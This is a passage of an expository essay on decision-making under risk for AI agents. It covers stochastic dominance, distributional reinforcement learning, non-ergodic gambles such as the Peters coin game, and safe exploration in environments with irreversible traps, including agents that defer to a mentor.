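The philosopher Christian Tarsney starts from a much weaker principle in *Exceeding Expectations* (2020). One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Both cautious and bold agents can accept his principle that an agent should never choose a dominated option.

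When the coin toss is considered alone, neither option dominates, because the sure payment is more likely to reach 40 and the toss is more likely to reach 100. But suppose the agent cares about the total value in the world, and this choice affects only a small part of it. Everything else contributes a random amount that is independent of the choice. This amount is equally likely to be positive or negative, its average size is 200, and its probability falls exponentially with size.

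| Total value of at least | Chance with the sure 40 | Chance with the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| −400 | 94.5% | 94.6% |
| −200 | 84.9% | 85.2% |
| 0 | 59.1% | 59.8% |
| 100 | 37.0% | 40.2% |
| 200 | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| 400 | 8.3% | 9.0% |

The toss now gives a better chance of reaching each level, including those not in the table. An agent that follows Tarsney's principle must therefore choose the toss, even though the agent chooses only once and started with no commitment to averages.

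With the same background risk, the agent doesn't have to accept the mugger's offer. Suppose it can take a sure 40 or a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of some enormous prize. It has a 94.5% chance of ending up with a total of at least −400 if it takes the sure 40, and a 93.2% chance if it takes the long shot. A bigger prize can't close this gap, because the agent will almost certainly not win it. Neither option dominates, so the agent may take the 40. Tarsney thus recovers much of the ordinary advice to maximise expected value without requiring agents to gamble on tiny chances of huge prizes.

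This depends on the background risk. If the rest of the world contributed an amount that averaged only 100 in size, the toss would no longer dominate. It also wouldn't dominate if the background risk followed a bell curve, however wide, because a bell curve's extreme values become rare too quickly. The argument also applies only to agents that care about the total. A robot whose designer wants it to finish one delivery has little background risk to combine with its choice.

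### What an agent has to keep track of

An agent can use these rules only if it knows more than the average return. Suppose the left path at the junction returns 10 on nine days in ten, but on the tenth the agent meets a snake and loses 30. The right path always returns 5.

| | Left path | Right path |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 6 | 5 |
| Average of the worst fifth of outcomes | −10 | 5 |
| Risk-weighted value, r(p) = p² | 2.4 | 5 |

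A reflex that has learned "left = 6" and "right = 5" goes left. It can't compute the other two rows from these values, because a 6 could come from a path that always returns 6 or from one with a snake.

A planner can keep the full range of simulated returns. If it runs 100 rollouts of the left path, about ten will include the snake. It can sort the returns and average the worst 20, a measure known as conditional value at risk. If its designer later wants a different degree of caution, the planner can rescore the same rollouts without new experience. Its world model has to produce varied outcomes, though. PlaNet ran one rollout for each sequence of actions, which was enough to compare averages but can't show how much the returns vary.

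Even many rollouts can miss a rare disaster. Twenty rollouts of the left path will miss the snake 12% of the time. A thousand rollouts will miss a one-in-a-million catastrophe 99.9% of the time, and the planner will treat its probability as zero. This resembles Monton's rule, but the threshold depends on the computing budget, and nobody has decided that the risk is small enough to ignore.

An agent can learn the spread of possible returns without simulating the future. In 2017, Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos introduced a form of distributional reinforcement learning in which a network learns probabilities for 51 possible levels of return. In an update similar to the temporal-difference rule, the agent takes the learned distribution for the next state, discounts it, shifts it by the reward just received, and moves its current prediction towards the result. Their agent still chose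 the action with the highest average return, and learning the distribution improved its scores on Atari games. In 2018, Dabney and colleagues used a related method to choose actions by other criteria, including the average of the worst outcomes.

Such an agent can avoid the snake by reflex, but if the snake moves to the other path, its learned distribution becomes outdated, just as a stored average would.

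A designer can also make an agent cautious without storing a distribution, by training it on the utility of the total return instead of the return itself. The average it learns is then an expected utility. However, the utility of a total usually isn't the sum of the utilities of its parts. If utility is the square root of reward, rewards of 64 and 36 have utilities of 8 and 6, which add up to 14, but their total of 100 has a utility of 10. The agent therefore has to remember how much it has already collected. Changing its attitude to risk later also means training it again.

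Averaging the worst outcomes is a special case of Buchak's rule, so it can cause the same trouble with plans. In the example with two coins, suppose the agent maximises the average of the worst half of outcomes. Before the first toss, planning to toss again scores 50 and planning to take the sure payment scores 40. If the first coin lands tails, the second toss scores 0 and the sure payment still scores 40. A planner that recalculates the score from its current state at every step will then abandon its original plan and take the sure payment. It could instead choose a response to every possible outcome at the start and keep to those choices, but in most tasks that would take far more computation than replanning as it goes.

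## What changes when a mistake cannot be undone?

An expected return averages over every trajectory a policy could produce, but a real agent experiences only one. If the agent can recover from its losses, its long-run average often ends up close to the average over trajectories. If a loss shrinks all later rewards or ends the trajectory, the two averages can diverge, and a policy with an excellent expected return can ruin the agent on nearly every trajectory.

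### Many agents or one life

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward process ergodic if the average reward of many agents at one moment equals the average reward of one agent over a very long time. In a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, the two averages agree in the long run if the agent always ends up moving among the same set of states, doesn't get locked into a fixed cycle, and receives rewards that depend only on its latest step. They can differ if the agent can enter a state it can't leave, the rules keep changing, or a reward depends on how much the agent has already collected.

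In a coin game from Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann's *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), an agent starts with 100 and stakes some share of its wealth on each toss of a fair coin. Heads wins 50% of the stake and tails loses 40%. If the agent always stakes everything, the four equally likely results after two tosses are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, a gain of 5% per toss, but three of the four are below 100. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply the agent's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. In a long game about half the tosses are heads, so the typical agent loses about 10% every two tosses, or about 5% per toss.

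If the agent stakes a share f of its wealth each time, the growth factors per round are

mean: 1 + 0.05f

typical: √((1 + 0.5f) × (1 − 0.4f)).

The mean grows fastest when f is 1. The typical result grows fastest when f is 1/4, at about 0.6% a round.

| Share staked | Mean after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds | Chance of ending above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 346 | 186 | 69% |
| 50% | 1,181 | 100 | 46% |
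| 100% | 13,150 | 0.52 | 14% |

A few huge winners produce the mean of 13,150. More rounds raise the mean and make the winners rarer. After 1,000 rounds, only about one in 7,000 agents that stake everything is still ahead.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, tested whether a standard learning algorithm would make this mistake. They used PPO, which adjusts a policy in small steps to raise its expected return, and let it choose the stake. After 100,000 training games, they ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds. The median agent finished with 0.00025. The mean was 115, far below the policy's expected return, because the wins that make up most of that return are too rare to appear reliably in 100 runs. Over a million runs, the mean was about 48,000.

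Planning wouldn't have protected the agent. A planner with a perfect model of the coin would also stake everything if it maximised expected wealth.

### Training for the typical outcome

When Baumann and colleagues rewarded PPO with the change in the logarithm of its wealth instead, the median rose to 5,645 and the mean over 100 runs to 15,883. The logarithm turns repeated multiplication into addition, so luck averages out over the rounds of a single game. An agent that staked exactly a quarter of its wealth every time would still do better, with a median of about 49,800. Some training runs got stuck staking nothing.

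In most tasks, nobody can tell in advance that the logarithm is the right transformation. The same researchers therefore estimate one from a recorded series of returns. They measure how the variance v of the rewards depends on the return so far, u, and rescale the return so that the variance stays roughly constant:

h(x) = ∫ du / √v(u).

In the coin game, the size of a win or loss is proportional to the agent's wealth, so v(u) is proportional to u² and the integral gives a logarithm. The method needs a whole series of returns before it can start. Its transformation also does not depend on the agent's state or action, which might matter in a more complicated task.

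Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, keep the ordinary objective and mix in the long-run growth rate G:

(1 − λ) × expected return + λ × G,

with λ between 0 and 1. To estimate G, they add up the rewards in a window of N steps and take the Nth root of the total's size, keeping its sign. This is a rough substitute for a true growth rate, but it copes with losses, which an ordinary geometric mean can't. The designer has to tune both λ and N, and the method so far works only with a fixed list of actions.

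Another fix is to keep the rewards the same and lengthen the training episodes. The agent faces the same bet many times in one episode and carries its winnings from one bet to the next, so it experiences the consequences of repeated risk before it updates its policy. Baumann and colleagues report that agents trained this way became cautious at about the probability of loss where caution gives the higher growth rate. But the agent has to learn how its situation changes over a long time, which is hard in a complex environment.

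All three methods have succeeded only in simple tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. An older approach, which maximises the average reward per step over an endless life, does not solve the problem. It takes an expectation over the coin tosses, so an agent using it would still stake everything.

### The robot and the crowd

Baumann and colleagues also describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point for every time step. A safe route takes 20 steps and earns 80 points. A direct route takes 10 steps and earns 90, but it goes through a crowd where there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The direct route has the higher average, at 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points per trip, but a robot that always takes it will almost certainly be destroyed eventually.

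The researchers present this as a case of averages misleading an agent. However, the average that misleads is the one for a single trip. The robot completes its kth direct trip only if it survives all k, which has a probability of 0.99^k, so its expected total over n trips is

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

The safe route earns 80n.

| Trips | Direct route, expected total | Safe route, total | Chance of surviving the direct route |
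|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 80 | 99% |
| 10 | 852 | 800 | 90% |
| 22 | 1,767 | 1,760 | 80% |
| 23 | 1,839 | 1,840 | 79% |
| 100 | 5,649 | 8,000 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 8,910 | 80,000 | 0.004% |

A robot that maximises its expected total points chooses the safe route if it plans over at least 23 trips. It needs no new objective or special aversion to risk, so the danger in this example comes from a short planning horizon. Heavy discounting has the same effect. If the robot multiplies future points by less than about 0.92 for each trip of delay, it will prefer the direct route through the crowd however many trips it expects to make. To maximise its expected total, a robot that will retire after 100 trips should take the safe route for the first 89 and the direct route for the last 11, when it has few future points left to lose.

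Lengthening the horizon makes the coin game worse, because staking everything has the highest expected return at every horizon, and by a growing margin. Winnings multiply, so a few winners can outweigh everyone else's ruin in the average, which makes the average itself the wrong measure to maximise. The robot, by contrast, can't earn more than 90 points on any trip, so a few lucky survivors can't make up for the robots that people destroy.

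### Does the coin game refute expected utility?

Peters thinks economists have relied on the wrong average since the eighteenth century. Peters (2011) remarks, to be provocative, that averaging over many copies of a system assumes infinitely many parallel universes, when there is only one real system. On this view, an agent should usually judge a gamble by how fast the agent's wealth would grow over time.

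Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory doesn't need parallel universes, repetition or ergodicity. It weighs possible outcomes, only one of which will happen, and it applies to a single choice by one person. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument, for instance, doesn't use repetition.

The theory can also handle the coin game. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, the expected gain in utility from staking a share f is

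½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f).

This is the logarithm of the typical growth factor, so it's highest at the same stake, one quarter. Peters and Alexander Adamou's *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) generalises this correspondence. An agent that maximises long-run growth behaves as if it had logarithmic utility when gains multiply, and as if it valued every unit of money equally when gains add up.

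The two sides still disagree about whether other utility functions are acceptable. An agent with a square-root utility function maximizes expected utility by staking half its wealth, but at that stake its typical wealth doesn't grow. An economist can call this a taste for risk, while someone who thinks growth is the right standard would call it a mistake.

Doctor and colleagues offer a counterexample to that standard. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 each round, which leaves her with a small fraction of a cent. Process B multiplies it by 10 with a probability of 0.9999 and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power of 200,000. More than 99.9% of the time, B leaves her with $10 million, and virtually everyone would choose it. Yet A has the higher growth rate, because it reduces her wealth by three powers of ten per round, while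 B reduces it by about 19 on average. Maximizing logarithmic utility leads to the same bad choice, so the example counts against that as well, but an economist is free to pick a different utility function.

The growth rate fails here because three rounds are too few for B's rare disaster to show up. Peters accepts that averages over time matter in practice only if there is enough time for the relevant range of outcomes to occur. The argument about the coin game is therefore about many tosses. An agent that will toss the coin once has an even chance of a profit and needs another reason to refuse, such as a utility function that levels off or the risk-weighted rule.

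*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people adapt to the difference. Eighteen people gambled on two days, starting each day with about $155. On one day, outcomes added or removed fixed sums, and on the other they multiplied the player's wealth. The players first watched how each of a set of images changed their money, then made 312 choices between pairs of those images without learning the results. At the end of each day, the researchers applied ten randomly selected gambles from those each player had chosen.

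Someone with linear utility and someone with logarithmic utility would choose differently in only 25 of the 312 choices. In those 25, people made the logarithmic choice 72% of the time on the multiplying day and 49% on the adding day. Across all the choices, a measure of risk aversion, which is 0 for linear utility and 1 for logarithmic utility, rose from about 0.15 on the adding day to 1.15 on the multiplying day. This shift is close to what growth theory predicts, although the 49–51 split on the adding day does not show a clear preference for linear utility.

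Doctor and colleagues object that Meder and colleagues analysed each choice as if it were the only one, even though players received only a final sum. They add that multiplicative gambles are harder to work out, and that people tend to be more cautious when they are unsure of the odds. This could explain much of the change in players' choices without any shift in utility.

### Learning where an error can be final

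The delivery robot already had a figure for the crowd's risk, 1%. An agent that has to discover such risks is in a worse position. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the simplest case the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell them apart in advance, and after trying one it is too late to use what it has learned, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without some further assumption.

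Most theories of learning assume that mistakes can be undone, either because the agent can get from any state to any other or because someone resets it after each episode. (Researchers use the word "ergodic" for the first kind of environment too, which often causes confusion.) Mistakes then waste time but do no permanent harm, so the agent can safely try everything.

Another way to get a guarantee is to judge the agent only from its current position. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does as well as possible from there, in any environment that a computer could simulate. By this standard, an agent in a trap performs perfectly, because nothing it could do there would be better.

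Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this weak guarantee is dangerous. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries a certain course of action ten times and never again, although it keeps getting the opportunity.
2. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has observed, but in that environment an eleventh try would bring the maximum reward forever.
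3. The agent can't tell the two environments apart. If it never makes the eleventh try, it stays short of the best possible result in the second one, which breaks the guarantee.
4. The agent must therefore keep trying every such course of action. If one of them destroys it with a probability of at least ε each time, its chance of surviving k tries is at most (1 − ε)^k, which shrinks towards zero.

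Under the strict version of the theorem, any event either happens or the agent loses any real chance of causing it. Cohen and colleagues apply this to the agent's own destruction. They argue that a real-world agent that can no longer find any way to destroy itself must have lost most of its abilities, which is why they use the term "incapacitated". This argument wouldn't apply to a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. The theorem also assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring.

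A learner can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. An agent that maximises expected return under its own beliefs may decide that one more experiment isn't worth the risk, and so may never find out what it missed. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out.

### Exploring without losing the way home

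*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) allows an agent to explore as long as it can probably get back. A policy is safe at level δ if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it has a probability of at least δ of returning home. At δ = 0.98, for example, a skier could go down a slope only if she were at least 98% sure of finding a lift back up.

An agent can't use an averaged model to check whether it will be able to return. Suppose a valley has a single gate, and the agent thinks the gate is equally likely to always open or never open. In the averaged model, the gate opens on half of all tries, so an agent that keeps pushing gets out within ten tries 99.9% of the time. But a gate that fails once will always fail, so the agent actually has a 50% chance of staying in the valley for good. The agent also needs one plan for returning that works in most of the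 worlds it considers possible, because knowing that a way back exists isn't enough.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so their method uses a stricter test that is quicker to compute but sometimes forbids safe exploration. They tried the method on a map of a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars, where a simulated rover could go down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. They measured learning by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

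| Required chance of getting home | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 98% | 7,680 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that checked its safety with the averaged model did as badly, even with a 98% safety requirement. Among the rovers that used the proper test, stricter requirements meant less learning. These results come from a single map, but they show that caution can speed up exploration when traps are common.

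The rover could do this because it measured the height of nearby squares from a distance, which let it rule out a crater without driving into it. An agent that can learn about a place only by going there cannot safely find out whether the place is a trap. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause's *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) avoids this problem with an agent that infers the safety of new states from those it already knows. The agent enters a state only if the state appears safe, can be reached from the known safe area, and has a path of safe states leading back. This rule also keeps the agent from reaching good states from which it cannot safely return.

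### Asking for help

An agent can also leave dangerous exploration to a mentor that knows better. Cohen and colleagues' agent Mentee explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that it eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the chance that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. In a simulated grid with permanent traps, they gave it a mentor that avoided the traps and otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and got more reward than the mentor. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. But the guarantee doesn't cover the actions Mentee chooses itself, and a wrong belief could still lead it into a trap.

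Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, handle those steps with a version of the maxmin rule. Their agent collects its most probable world models until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, and picks the policy whose worst expected return among them is highest. The agent defers to its mentor if the mentor seems likely to do much better than that worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event that has not happened before, so its designers don't have to list the disasters they are worried about.

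The same protection rules out good surprises, because the theorem applies to unprecedented cures as well as unprecedented accidents. The theorem also requires the true environment to be among the agent's models, and the calculation is far too large to carry out as stated.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) take a non-Bayesian approach in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. This is much more demanding than the usual aim of keeping the average error small. An average risk of 1% per round might count as good performance, but over 10,000 rounds the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe would be practically zero.

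"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" shows that, in general, an agent either keeps asking its mentor for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor can always avoid one. The agent can do better if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class simple enough to learn in a world without catastrophes, and if advice carries over between similar situations. The second condition requires that using the mentor's advice for situation x′ in situation x, instead of doing what the mentor would do in x, lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some fixed L. The agent can then act alone in familiar situations and ask in unfamiliar ones. As the number of rounds grows, its total extra risk compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks both go to zero.

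The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so an agent that falls into a trap early is still measured against a mentor who may have avoided it. The gap in reward per step goes to zero, but it can do so very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the guaranteed limit on the gap shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Halving that limit takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1 and about four million times as many when n is 10. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so although the proof shows that such learning is possible, it doesn't show that it's practical.

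### When imagined errors can replace real ones

An agent with a world model may be able to avoid irreversible mistakes by imagining an action before taking it, so that, in Popper's phrase, its hypotheses die in its stead. Imagining a fall helps only if the model predicts that the fall will hurt the agent. The model therefore has to be right about places the agent has never visited, including traps, where the agent can't safely collect its own data.

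Suppose the delivery robot believes that the crowd destroys it on one trip in a thousand, when the true figure is one in a hundred. Over a working life of 100 trips, its model gives the direct route through the crowd an expected total of 8,560, against 8,000 for the safe route. The robot chooses the crowd, earns 5,649 on average, and has a 63% chance of being destroyed. More rollouts would make the 8,560 estimate more precise, but they would not correct the mistaken risk it is based on.

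The robot's own experience won't correct the error in time. Surviving 100 direct trips favours the lower risk by only about 2.5 to 1, because 37% of robots would survive that many even at the higher risk. And a robot that still works has no record of being destroyed, whatever the true risk is.

The knowledge has to come from elsewhere. The rover got it by looking from a distance, and Mentee got it from a mentor. A model can also apply a rule it learned where errors were harmless, as when agents learned how walls work in simple mazes and used this in new ones. Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising children. Parents try to keep their children's surroundings safe enough to explore, so that a child may break an arm but not her neck. By the time she is on her own, she should recognise which experiments are too dangerous to try. A robot can learn in a similar way in a simulator that reproduces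 the dangers correctly, although Plaut and colleagues expect any sufficiently general agent to meet situations its training left out.

An agent can also learn the risk from other agents' disasters. If 1,000 robots each made one trip through the crowd and shared their records, they would lose about ten robots, and the rest could put the correct risk into their models before planning another trip.
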